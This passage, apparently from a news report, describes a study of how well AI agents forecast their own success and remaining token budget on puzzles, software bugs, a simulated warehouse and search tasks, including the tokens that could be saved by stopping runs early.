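On runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and that share fell sharply only in the last fifth. Asking again on later turns didn't reliably improve the predictions. On the box-pushing puzzle, Gemini 3.1 Pro's predictions of success and failure were much better when scored over all turns than on the first turn alone, but Qwen3 235B's were worse on software bugs.

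Even so, Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each recorded run at the first "impossible" would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens that the five models spent on failed runs, depending on the model, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These savings don't account for the tokens needed to produce the estimates. They were largest on software bugs and in the simulated warehouse, where the researchers had set the targets so that half of the cases were out of reach.

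Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the value of a success. Suppose 100 runs each cost the same and 60 succeed. A rule that halves the cost of the 40 failures but loses three successes saves the cost of 20 runs. The rule is worth using only if a success is worth less than the cost of about seven runs.

A simple calculation sometimes does as well as the model. In the warehouse game, Lin and colleagues compared the midpoints of the models' ranges with an extrapolation that multiplied average use per turn so far by the number of turns left. The models were usually better at forecasting storage space, but for money the extrapolation was often about as good. The extrapolation requires the number of turns left, which is set in advance in the warehouse game but not when an agent is fixing a bug.

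Training improved the models' estimates on the kind of task they were trained on but, like a log of past runs, carried over poorly to other kinds. Small models trained to estimate remaining tokens on the box-pushing puzzle kept 17% to 36% of their score when tested on search questions, and a model trained on search questions kept 35% on the puzzle.
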